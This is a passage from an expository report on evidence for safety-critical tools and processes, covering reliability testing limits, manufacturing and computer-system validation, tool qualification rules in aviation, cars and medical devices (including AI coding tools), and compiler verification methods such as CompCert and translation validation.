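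This limits process evidence as well as product testing. To show by experiment that a method of writing software produces such reliable programs, researchers would have to measure the reliability of a sample of programs written that way, and each measurement would take impossibly long. Butler and Finelli see little hope of deriving the answer from fundamental laws, because programming errors arise in the human mind. A manufacturer can extrapolate from a few minutes of heat because it knows how heat kills spores, but researchers can't similarly calculate how often a program will fail from knowing that its team followed a good method.

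AI models currently have the same problem. If a model completes 3,000 representative tasks without an error, this is evidence that its error rate on similar tasks is below about one in 1,000. Demonstrating a lower rate requires proportionally more tasks. Somebody also has to decide whether each of the 3,000 answers was correct, so this measurement depends on a good checker for the sample.

The argument is weaker for less demanding requirements and for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test time falls from 1.1 million years to about 16 months. They doubt that many real-time systems are like this. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case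 but probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". Such levels are enough for many purposes. A company that can tolerate one bad result in 1,000, because someone will notice and correct it, can get the evidence it needs in a few thousand trials.

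### The stages of process validation

Most manufacturing processes are less well understood than steam sterilisation, so manufacturers have to learn how a process behaves before relying on it. Process validation divides this work into stages. Tartal's main example is again the heat sealer for sterile packages.

Installation qualification shows that the machine is suitable and correctly installed. Staff check, for example, that it has the right electrical supply, enough space around it for cooling, and calibrated instruments. These checks matter because later results mean little if the temperature display is wrong.

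In operational qualification, engineers vary the sealer's settings to find those that give strong seals. Too much heat damages the material, and too little leaves a gap. The engineers may push the machine until seals fail, as long as they keep those packages away from the normal supply. In this stage, the manufacturer learns how the settings affect the seals and the limits within which the process works.

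Performance qualification then tests whether the process works under ordinary production conditions. Trained staff follow the approved procedures, and the engineers no longer expect failures. Tartal recommends covering different operators, production lines and shifts, and considering slower changes such as summer humidity. He has noticed that night shifts don't always work the same way as day shifts.

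Manufacturers used to make three successful runs at this stage almost by habit. Tartal says that three is "no longer the magic number" and that manufacturers should justify the number they choose, for example statistically. Three successful runs alone provide very little statistical evidence. A process that fails 30% of the time will pass three runs in a row about 34% of the time, and three successes rule out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence. If three runs are convincing, it is because the engineers already know from the previous stage how the process responds to change and how far the normal settings are from the point of failure.

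After approval, the manufacturer monitors the process against action limits set inside the specification limits, so that staff can correct a sealer that is getting hotter before it produces a bad seal. Measurements are more useful for this than pass or fail results, because seals can keep passing while their strength falls towards the limit.

Changes to a process can make the earlier evidence irrelevant. The FDA describes a tablet maker that replaces one type of blender with another and keeps the old mixing time. If the new blender mixes less well, some tablets will contain much more of the drug than others, even though staff followed the validated procedure exactly. The manufacturer therefore has to assess each change and repeat the parts of the validation it affects. For the heat sealer, Tartal's examples of changes include new packaging material and even moving the machine to another part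 of the building. For sterilisers under parametric release, PIC/S expects revalidation at least once a year even if nothing has changed.

All of this assumes that the manufacturer will make the same product many times. In its guideline, the FDA accepts that process validation may be of limited use for a product made individually or only once. It expects the manufacturer to test such a product much more extensively and combine the results with data from the production run.

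### Computer-system validation

Computers control most modern production equipment and keep the records used to release batches, so regulators expect manufacturers to validate the computers too. Three documents have shaped how manufacturers do this. The US rule 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records and signatures, and EU Annex 11 covers computerised systems in drug manufacturing. Many companies use GAMP 5, an industry guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, to meet both.

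A drug manufacturer might use a program to read the temperature sensors in a steriliser and decide whether each load passes. The manufacturer begins with user requirements, which state what the program has to do. One requirement might be to reject a load if any sensor reads below 121°C during a 15-minute exposure.

The manufacturer then classifies the risk by what a fault could do to patients, the product and the records, and by how much of the software is new. GAMP 5 distinguishes infrastructure such as operating systems, standard products used as supplied, products that the company configures, and custom code. Custom code normally needs the most testing, because no other customer has used it. A steriliser program that a company wrote itself and that can release a batch would be near the top for both potential harm and novelty.

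Testers next check the program against each requirement and record which test covers it. They might supply one temperature record that stays at 122°C and another that drops to 120.8°C for 30 seconds. They should also disconnect a sensor, because a program that ignores missing readings could pass the first two tests and then accept a load whose coldest corner nobody measured.

Once the system is in use, an audit trail protects its records. If an operator changes a reading from 120.8°C to 121.2°C, Part 11 requires the system to record the time of the change automatically and to preserve the old value. Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, the reason should also be recorded. Under parametric release, batches are released without a sterility test, so a false temperature record could put a non-sterile batch on the market.

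Change control applies the rule about the tablet blender to software. Before installing an update, the manufacturer works out which requirements it could affect and tests them again. A system is in a validated state if evidence supports its current version and configuration and every change since the original validation has gone through this procedure. Annex 11 also calls for periodic reviews to confirm that the system is still in this state. An unassessed update can end the validated state even if the program still works perfectly, because the manufacturer no longer has grounds for saying that it does.

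These tests cover only selected inputs, and the manufacturer has no law like the one for heat to cover the rest, so a fault may remain there. An unchanged conventional program normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so a test it passed last year is still informative. Many AI models can answer the same question differently each time, which is one of the difficulties behind the EU's draft Annex 22 on AI in drug manufacturing.

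### Documents and confidence

Critics of validation, especially of computer-system validation, often say that it produces documents more than confidence. A tester can complete 200 scripted steps, take a screenshot of each and collect every signature without once disconnecting a sensor to see how the system responds. Inspectors see the records more often than they see the process running, so a company has an incentive to perfect the records. This optimisation pressure can weaken process evidence, just as training against a test can weaken the test.

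The FDA has accepted part of the criticism. The agency warned in its 2011 guidance that qualifying equipment without understanding the process "may not lead to adequate assurance of quality", as quoted by Kneat, a company that sells validation software. The FDA's 2026 guidance on software assurance also lets device makers match the amount of testing and documentation to the risk.

In one of the agency's older cases, a company made a skin solution with water from a deionizer, a device that removes dissolved salts. The company relied on the deionizer's built-in indicator to show when it needed recharging and cleaning. The indicator measured conductivity, which depends on salts and not on bacteria, and the product turned out to contain a disease-causing microorganism. More careful records of its readings would not have helped. Someone had to know that bacteria tend to build up in deionizers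 and test the water for them.

*Quality System Regulation Process Validation* (Tartal, 2015) reports that, among production controls at device makers, FDA inspectors in 2014 most often cited the requirement to validate processes, with 175 of 1,197 observations. This shows that many companies had not fully met the requirement, but not how many of their products were defective. Inspectors can cite a company for a missing signature or an untested process, and only the untested process is a reason to doubt the product.

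The criticism applies much less to steam sterilisation, where the documents report experiments that could have contradicted the model. If the spores had survived longer than predicted, the manufacturer would have had to change the cycle. Operational qualification of the heat sealer can provide the same kind of evidence, because engineers look for the settings at which seals fail. Three signed reports of successful runs at the normal settings are weaker evidence, because they could look the same for a sealer running one degree from failure.

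## Rules that require tool assurance when outputs go unchecked

Regulators in several industries decide how much evidence to require about a process or software tool based on how well its output is checked afterwards. A company needs little such evidence if somebody checks the output well enough, but otherwise it has to show that the process or tool is reliable.

A generator's error rate has less effect on how many defects remain when a later check catches more of them. This supports requiring tool assurance when outputs go unchecked. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and cars all work under some version of this rule, although they differ on what counts as a check.

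### Medical devices

Until February 2026, 21 CFR 820.75 required US device makers to validate a process if its results "cannot be fully verified by subsequent inspection and test". Clause 7.5.6 of the international standard ISO 13485, which now applies instead, covers any process whose output "cannot be or is not verified" by later monitoring or measurement, so that deficiencies appear only once the product is in use. *Understanding Process Validation Requirements for Orthopedic Products*, a BONEZONE trade article for makers of implants and surgical instruments, quotes both rules.

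The words "or is not" extend the ISO clause to outputs that a company could check but doesn't. Suppose a worker cuts 500 metal parts a day by hand and an inspector measures every one. Neither the old rule nor the ISO clause would require validation. If the company then decided to measure only one part in 50, an inspector could still measure the other 490, so the old rule, read literally, would not apply to them. The ISO clause would apply if a badly cut part would be discovered only in use.

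Heat treatment is a more realistic case. According to BONEZONE, a manufacturer can test the hardness of a metal part, but the test leaves a dent and is usually too expensive to run on every piece. Under the old rule, Tartal treated validation in such cases as the manufacturer's choice. That choice is now narrower. In a talk reported by Craven (2026) in *MedCon*, Michelle Glembin of the FDA said that a manufacturer that does not choose verification still has to validate.

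The new words make no difference to package sealing or injection moulding, where the strength tests destroy the product. A moulded clip also shows the effect of the clause's reference to use. Assembly workers will notice if the clip is too large to fit into its housing, but a brittle clip will fit and then break in a patient's home.

Tartal adds that manufacturers "validate processes" but "qualify people". So for hand cutting, most of the process evidence would be about the worker's training. If a machine did the cutting, the old rule on automated processes would also have required validation.

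The change in wording may matter less in practice than it appears to. The FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) describes the requirements of ISO 13485 as, taken together, substantially similar to the old ones. The two texts also share a history, since the FDA wrote in its 1996 commentary that it had matched the phrase "fully verified" to an earlier ISO standard. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that two groups of experts independently reached the same answer.

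Manufacturers still have to judge which properties need checking. Glembin warned them not to consider only those that are easy to measure. Seal width is easy to measure, for example, but a wide seal can be weak. She also said that the decision depends on the risk to patients and that manufacturers can revisit it if problems appear.

Production volume also matters. BONEZONE estimates that a typical validation with five production runs takes almost 300 parts, which could be several years' production for some implants. Ruling out a defect rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 good parts in a row, or 295 over five runs, which is close to that estimate. For implants made in such small quantities, BONEZONE recommends inspecting every part.

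### Aircraft software

Aviation has a similar rule for the software tools that engineers use. DO-178C is the main guidance for aircraft software, and its companion, DO-330, covers tool qualification, the evidence a company needs before it may rely on a tool's unchecked output. *AC 20-115D* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives that these documents set for their software's level. The relevant levels run from A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, to D, for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

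Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). The paper comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the bodies that publish DO-178C. For example, a tool might turn engineers' diagrams into source code for level A software. If engineers review the code against the diagrams, the tool needs no qualification. If they skip the review, the tool has to meet the 76 objectives of TQL-1, the highest tool qualification level.

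A tool's qualification level depends on the aircraft software's level and on which of three criteria the tool meets. The table follows the *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* by LDRA, a company that sells testing tools.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
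| Criterion 2: miss an error, when its results also justify cutting other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error, with no other steps cut | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an analysis tool searches a program for places where it might divide by zero. If engineers use the tool only to replace their own search, it meets criterion 3. If they also rely on its report to skip tests of how the program handles zeros, it meets criterion 2, because an error the tool misses has fewer chances of being found later.

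Most tools are at TQL-5, which has only 14 objectives. The user group calls this a "full black box approach" because the company has to show what the tool does in its intended use but does not need any evidence about how the vendor developed it. A company qualifying a code generator for level A software has to provide much more, including evidence about the generator's development.

The exemption for verified output is harder to use for tools that look for errors. An engineer can compare generated code with a diagram, but a report listing no errors contains little to review. The user group says independent verification has to confirm the activity the tool replaced, so somebody would have to repeat the search.

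The rule also covers tools that make other tools. Under DO-330, as quoted by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool that could introduce errors into another tool's output needs the same qualification level as the other tool. If an AI model writes a TQL-1 code generator and nobody verifies the model's work, the model must also be qualified at TQL-1. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by using an unchecked tool to write the code generator instead of the final software.

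### Cars

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be. The standard also requires confidence in the software tools engineers use.

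Engineers first rate the tool's impact. The rating is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could do neither. They then rate their confidence that the rest of the development process will prevent or catch the tool's errors as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or low (TD3). Together, the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

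| Tool impact | High confidence in detection (TD1) | Medium (TD2) | Low (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TI1) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Possible (TI2) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The numbers run in the opposite direction from aviation's, so TCL3 is the most demanding level.

At TCL2 and TCL3, a company can qualify the tool by citing earlier use, evaluating how the vendor developed it, testing it, or showing that the vendor followed a safety standard. For the most dangerous hazards, ISO 26262 recommends the last two methods more strongly.

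The middle column is the main difference from the aviation rule. In aviation, a tool must be qualified unless the company verifies its output. ISO 26262 gives partial credit for checks that would probably catch an error. This is closer to how checks work, although engineers still have to decide what counts as medium confidence.

### Restocking a factory

The FDA now applies similar reasoning to software that companies use to make devices or manage their quality. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), issued the day after the new device rule took effect, gives nonbinding recommendations for this software, including AI tools. It does not cover the software inside a device.

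A software function poses a "high process risk" if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The FDA illustrates this with two factory systems that automatically order materials and have them delivered to the right part of the production line. In one factory, a qualified person checks the materials before use. The software might order the wrong plastic, but the person should reject it, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the other factory, the software also checks the materials and no person looks at them first. The wrong plastic could therefore end up in a device, so the manufacturer rates the risk as high.

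The ordering software could be identical in both factories. If it sends the wrong material once in 1,000 deliveries and the person catches 99 out of 100 mistakes, wrong material reaches production once in 100,000 deliveries. Without the person or any other check, it reaches production once in 1,000.

An automated check could be as good as the person or better, but it could also repeat the original mistake. If the materials database lists the wrong part number, the software will order the wrong plastic, scan its barcode and find that it matches the database. A person who knows what the plastic should look like might notice the error. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer has already tested the material identification system and the barcode scanners, and it then does whatever further work the risk to patients requires.

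The rating affects how much evidence the manufacturer collects. For a high-risk function, the FDA suggests considering tests with written steps and expected results. For other functions, testers may explore the software without a script. The agency allows either method for any function. Manufacturers can also reduce the work if they test every output of the process that the software controls.

Two functions of the same program can have different risk ratings. A manufacturer might use a spreadsheet to record the temperature of a curing process, in which heat hardens a material. The FDA considers this use low risk, and checking the vendor and the installation may be enough. If the manufacturer adds a formula that calculates whether the process is still working properly, it may have to validate that formula.

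### One AI coding tool under each set of rules

Suppose a company asks an AI model to write a function that reads a temperature sensor and turns off a heater when the temperature exceeds a set limit. The sensor reports zero when it fails, but the model mistakenly writes the function to treat that zero as a cold heater and leave the power on.

If the function is part of level A aircraft software, engineers can use the model without qualifying it as long as they independently verify the code to the standard DO-178C requires. They would need to include a failed sensor in the requirements or tests to find this mistake. If they accept the code without verifying it, the model needs qualification at TQL-1. Asking the same model to review its own code doesn't help, because the verification has to be independent of the tool.

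If a person writes the function and the model only replaces the human reviewer, the model could miss an error but not insert one. It would then need only TQL-5, even for level A software, as long as the company doesn't use the model's review to justify cutting other steps. The qualification requirements are therefore much less demanding for an AI reviewer than for an AI programmer.

In a car, the model is in class TI2 because it could introduce a dangerous error. If the company's reviews and tests would very probably catch such errors, the model is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. If the company only tries the heater a few times with a working sensor, it should have little confidence that it would catch them, which puts the model at TCL3.

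At a medical device factory, the function might control the temperature of a heat sealer. Temperature affects the strength of the seals, so the function poses a high process risk. The manufacturer therefore has to validate the control program for its intended use, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. It can do this by testing the program, without qualifying the AI model separately. If the manufacturer used a model on the production line to accept or reject seals with no human review, the model itself would be high-risk software.

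Aviation and automotive bodies have begun to say how these rules apply to AI tools. In a 2026 paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the existing rule to AI tools, writing that they may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If a company relies on an unverified output in a safety-related activity, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA's first proposed AI regulation leaves generative AI to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

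For now, companies that use generative AI in safety-critical work mostly have to verify what it produces. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, says that AI's probabilistic results don't fit qualification processes well, and that a human has to stay in the loop until the standard changes. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that the bodies that assess car makers' safety evidence have no formal criteria yet for accepting AI-generated evidence, and calls for experts to review all of it. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) notes that a draft standard, ISO 22440, includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The existence of a qualification process does not show that a generative model could pass it.

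### Relying on inspection alone

In its 1996 commentary on the rule, the FDA wrote that all processes require "some degree of qualification, verification, or validation", and that manufacturers "should not rely solely on inspection and testing" to ensure that their processes are adequate. According to BONEZONE, this is hard to reconcile with the rule itself, which seems to let manufacturers skip validation when inspection is good enough. BONEZONE notes that "should" does not create a legal obligation, so it can still recommend inspecting every part when production is very small.

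The FDA has good reason for its advice, because the rules tend to treat verification as something a company either does or doesn't do, but most checks miss some defects. Suppose a company's reviews and tests catch 99% of faulty functions. If an AI model gets one function in ten wrong, about one accepted function in 900 will be faulty. If a code generator gets one in 10,000 wrong, only about one accepted function in a million will be. Under the aviation rule, neither tool needs qualification if the company's checks count as verification, yet the defect rates differ by a factor of more than 1,000. A company that knew only that it had verified the code could not tell which rate to expect.

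Instead of fully qualifying every tool, the company could measure how often each tool's code fails review, and investigate or stop using any tool with a high failure rate. That takes much less work than meeting 76 objectives, and it would quickly identify the tool that is wrong one time in ten. It would not reveal faults that the reviewers always miss.

In the 1996 commentary, the FDA also made the rules on accepting products more flexible. One commenter had complained that the draft overemphasized inspection and testing. The FDA agreed and replaced "inspection and test" with "acceptance activities", which can include supplier audits. A manufacturer can therefore use evidence about how a supplier works when deciding whether to accept a delivery.

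Manufacturers also have to consider whether their checkers work. Some asked the FDA to let automated readers inspect device labels in place of people. The FDA refused because the readers had missed errors that led to several recalls. Companies often programmed the readers with only the basic label, so the readers did not check details such as expiry dates. The agency kept this position in its 2024 rule. Manufacturers may use automated readers, but a person has to examine at least a representative sample of the labels the readers have checked.

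Such a sample will catch a reader that ignores expiry dates if a whole batch has the wrong date, because any label in the sample will show the error. It often misses rare errors, for the same reason that a 20-unit sterility test seldom detects contamination in one vial in 1,000.

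## Compilers: proving the tool correct or checking each translation

Aviation rules let a company either qualify a software tool or verify what the tool produces. Researchers have done both for compilers with mathematical proofs, so the two options can be compared on the effort they require and the guarantees they give.

Compilers translate source code in a language such as C into machine code, and most also optimise the program, rewriting it to run faster. A miscompilation is a translation that does something the source program does not allow. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from a version of the GCC compiler that shipped with Ubuntu Linux. A five-line function tests whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled version evaluates the comparison as true. A programmer could not find the error by reading the function, because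 the source code is correct.

Miscompilations matter most for software that people have checked carefully. Engineers usually prove properties of the source code, and a compiler bug can mean those proofs no longer hold for the program that runs. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports that makers of safety-critical software have responded by turning off all optimisations, which makes the program slower, and by reviewing the compiler's output by hand, which is slow.

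### Proving the compiler correct

Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. Its theorem is

for all S, C and B ∉ Wrong: if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

S is a source program and C is a compiled program. B is an observable behaviour, which consists of a program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops or runs forever. S ⇓ B means that S has behaviour B when it runs, and Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler successfully produced C. Wrong is the set of behaviours in which a program does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. In words, if compilation succeeds and the source program has a well-defined behaviour, the compiled program has the same behaviour.

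This version assumes that a program's behaviour depends only on its inputs. But the C standard sometimes leaves the compiler a choice, such as which part of an expression to calculate first. The more general requirement is that the compiled program does only what the source program allows.

The theorem doesn't cover source programs that read past the end of an array. It also still holds if the compiler reports an error instead of producing a program. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so developers still need ordinary testing to find out whether CompCert compiles the programs they care about.

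The 2009 version compiled programs in 14 passes, using eight intermediate languages. Leroy's team defined each language formally and proved that each pass preserves behaviour, typically by showing that every step of the program before the pass corresponds to steps with the same visible effects in the program after it. The project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and about three quarters of those lines were proof. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12% slower on average than those compiled by GCC at its second optimisation level.

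According to Leroy, the proof did not cover the parser, the assembler, the linker, the software that turned the Coq code into a working program, or Coq itself. It also took the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions as given. Leroy considers these definitions perhaps the most delicate part, because a proof about a formal version of C is useful only if that version matches what programmers mean by C.

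### Checking each translation

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced the alternative, translation validation, in 1998. After each run of the compiler, a separate program called a validator compares the source with the compiled version and tries to show that they behave the same way. If it can't, compilation stops. Nobody has to prove anything about the compiler itself. Pnueli's group first applied the method to a language used in control systems, and in 2000 George Necula built a validator that could handle most of the optimisations in GCC.

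Necula's validator used symbolic execution, which works with formulas instead of numbers. Suppose a program contains three instructions:

1. a := x + y
2. b := a × 2
3. y := x + 1

The second instruction needs the result of the first, so the processor may have to wait. An optimiser can use that time by moving the third instruction up. The validator represents the starting values as x₀ and y₀ and computes each variable's final value.

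| Variable | Original order (1, 2, 3) | Order 1, 3, 2 | Order 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x₀ + y₀ | x₀ + y₀ | x₀ + (x₀ + 1) |
| b | (x₀ + y₀) × 2 | (x₀ + y₀) × 2 | (x₀ + (x₀ + 1)) × 2 |
| y | x₀ + 1 | x₀ + 1 | x₀ + 1 |

The validator accepts the order 1, 3, 2 because all three formulas match the original. It rejects 3, 1, 2, which changes y before the program has used the old value. Comparing formulas is stronger than running a test because the formulas cover all starting values. A test with x = 3 and y = 4 would pass the faulty version, because x + 1 equals y.

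Comparing final values can miss a crash. The instructions "x := x / 0; x := 1" leave x with the same final formula as "x := 1" alone, but they crash at the division. The validator in Tristan and Leroy's *Formal Verification of Translation Validators* (2008) therefore also lists the operations in each block that could fail. It rejects the new block if its list contains anything that the original's does not.

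A validator can also reject a correct translation. If an optimiser replaced a × 2 with a + a, the program would behave identically, but a validator that compares formulas symbol by symbol would reject the change. Necula's validator avoided some of these false alarms by applying rules of arithmetic. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so a validator that never accepts a wrong translation must reject some correct ones, unless it handles only a limited class of changes.

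### A proven validator around an unproven optimiser

Validators can have bugs too, and a compiler bug will get through if the validator has a matching one. They are also hard to test. As Tristan and Leroy point out, correct translations are easy to find, but it is difficult to assemble a good collection of incorrect ones. Their solution was to prove the validator correct. Writing V for the validator and S ≈ C for "C preserves the behaviour of S", they proved that

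if V(S, C) = true, then S ≈ C

The compiler then runs an unproven optimiser, gives the result to V, and outputs it only if V accepts. Otherwise it reports an error. If the compiler outputs a program C, V must have accepted it, so C preserves the behaviour of S. This holds whatever the optimiser does, even if it is full of bugs or makes its choices at random.

The guarantee is the same as for a compiler with a direct proof, since CompCert's theorem also applies only when compilation succeeds. But the combined compiler may report an error for a program that the optimiser translated correctly.

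Tristan and Leroy built validators for two optimisations that reorder instructions, as in the example above. This took one person-year and about 11,000 lines of Coq. They tried the validators on about a dozen programs, and all passed. The validators also caught errors the researchers had planted in the optimisers and one they had made by accident. Checking usually took about as long as optimising, but around ten times as long for an encryption program.

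The second example is register allocation. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage locations, so a compiler has to decide which values to keep in them. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs different values from both at once. CompCert already assigned registers with an unproven routine and used a proven checker to look for conflicts. Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, developed a proven validator for the whole step, including moving values to memory when the registers are full. The validator works backwards through each function and tracks which variable has to equal which register for the rest of the function to be correct. Developers could then try new allocation methods without redoing any proofs.

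Blazy, Robillard and Appel instead proved a register allocator correct directly, which took 4,800 lines of proof. According to a post from Inria, this avoids the main drawback of a checker, that the compiler may stop if the unproven code finds no acceptable solution. CompCert's developers could choose either method for each pass, because both give equally strong guarantees and the proofs of neighbouring passes fit together either way.

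### What random testing found

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. These programs avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard and don't depend on the 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, so each has one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug.

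Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority.

CompCert's first silent miscompilations came from its unproven front end. One function checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled version returned false. The researchers found five similar bugs, and Leroy's team extended the proof to cover more of the front end in response. The formal description of the PowerPC processor also caused a problem because it omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced instructions that exceeded the limit, but the assembler rejected them.

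The researchers found no bugs that produced wrong code in the proven middle part of CompCert, where the optimisations happen, even after about six CPU-years of testing. They found such bugs in the middle of every other compiler they tested, which is good evidence that the proof made a difference. However, Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or several other common features, so the tests did not cover these.

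Knight and Leveson saw independently written programs give the same wrong answer, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers do so. They suggest that this is because most compiler bugs arise in the middle part, which differs a lot between compilers.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes several miscompilations found in CompCert since then, which came from unproven code or from the way CompCert interpreted C. In one case, an unproven routine for copying blocks of memory produced wrong code on four types of processor, with no warning. In another, CompCert printed the arguments of a rare arithmetic instruction in the wrong order. The formal model of the processor also had mistakes, omitting some registers that certain operations overwrite. These mistakes probably did no harm at the time, but a developer could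 have proved a new optimisation correct against the faulty model even though it produced wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé worry less about Coq, even though people have found about one critical bug in it per year. They think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally prove something false without inspection or testing catching it. That argument assumes honest developers and would not cover a deliberate search for flaws, as the false Collatz proof in Lean illustrates.

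### Checking LLVM with Alive2

LLVM has around 2.6 million lines of C++ and hundreds of contributors, which makes a complete proof impractical. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) instead built a validator for it, *Alive2*. It takes a function before and after an optimisation and uses an automatic solver to check whether any input could make the new version do something the old one could not. The new version is allowed to do less, because compilers often change the meaning of code in permitted ways, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*.

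The team ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own tests. It reported 121 violations, of which 15 came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail in this situation. The team reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, who had fixed 28 by publication, some with the team's patches. LLVM normally passed these tests because they compared its output with the text a developer expected. A test would still pass if that text contained the same mistake as the optimiser's output.

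Results were more mixed for whole applications. The researchers compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, and checked about 24,000 cases in which an optimisation had changed a function. The table shows the combined results.

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Used a feature that Alive2 did not support | 12,840 | 53% |

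A compiler that kept only verified changes would have discarded more than three quarters of the changes it made. The programs would have been slower but still usable, because the compiler could have kept the unoptimised version of each function. Rejecting a change does much less harm when there is an older version to fall back on.

A verified result from Alive2 is also weaker than one from a proven validator. Alive2 checks only a limited number of iterations of each loop, and its designers preferred to miss some bugs rather than annoy developers with false alarms. It caught 29 of the 36 known LLVM bugs they tested it on. They also found six bugs in the solver that could produce wrong answers.

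### Using both methods together

The French company Framatome now uses both methods for software that can shut down nuclear reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, such as adders and switches, and a code generator turns it into C. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a separate program that checks that the C code has the same blocks and connections as the diagram, and that each block runs before any block that needs its result. This program shares no source code with the generator, to reduce the chance that both contain the same mistake. CompCert compiles the C code only after the code passes these checks.

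Berard and Kreckel say there is broad agreement that nuclear software tools need both thorough checks of their output and convincing evidence that they preserve meaning. This is stricter than the aviation rule, under which either can be enough. Berard and Kreckel still expect engineers to test the complete system.

Their own work concerns the same memory-copying routine that had caused silent miscompilations. In an experimental version of CompCert, they replaced most of this unproven code with proven code and used an unproven optimiser with a proven checker to merge neighbouring copies. These changes and a small one to the code generator made the functions that copy input signals almost twice as fast. Framatome has not yet adopted them.

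They also write that CompCert's bug rate is orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers, but their evidence is the 2011 Csmith study, which didn't measure a bug rate for CompCert. The other compilers have also changed a great deal since then. The study still supports the narrower claim that CompCert's proven part had far fewer bugs than the corresponding parts of the other compilers.

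Other projects use only part of this chain. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which checks C code generated from the specification language Copilot. CopilotVerifier relies on the ordinary compiler Clang to interpret the C code, so a bug in Clang could make CopilotVerifier's results wrong. The developers had tried CompCert, but at the time it did not support many of the processors their users needed.

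A verified compiler can also be a poor fit for a program that has already been proved correct. Gernot Heiser leads the design of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved it correct in a different proof assistant from CompCert's. Monniaux and Boulmé quote his argument that nobody can be certain CompCert and the seL4 proofs make the same assumptions about C. He therefore prefers to compile the kernel with GCC and validate the result.

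### When the source code is clean but the compiler is not

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a flaw that reading source code would not reveal. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, he imagines altering a C compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a C compiler, it inserts both changes into the result. He builds and installs this version, then restores the original source code. The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler still inserts both changes into every new C compiler it builds.

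CompCert's proof doesn't rule out this attack, because it applies only to CompCert's source code. The OCaml compiler turns that code into a running program, and a corrupted OCaml compiler could insert a flaw. Translation validation could expose the secret password by comparing the compiled login program with its source, but only if the attacker's compiler had not also corrupted the validator.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed a reply called diverse double-compiling. Suppose a user suspects a compiler that is said to have compiled itself from clean source code. The user first compiles that source with an unrelated compiler. The result will contain different instructions from the suspect compiler but should behave as the source describes. The user then compiles the same source again with this new compiler. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the second result should match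 it byte for byte. If it contains Thompson's changes, the two will differ, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same changes.

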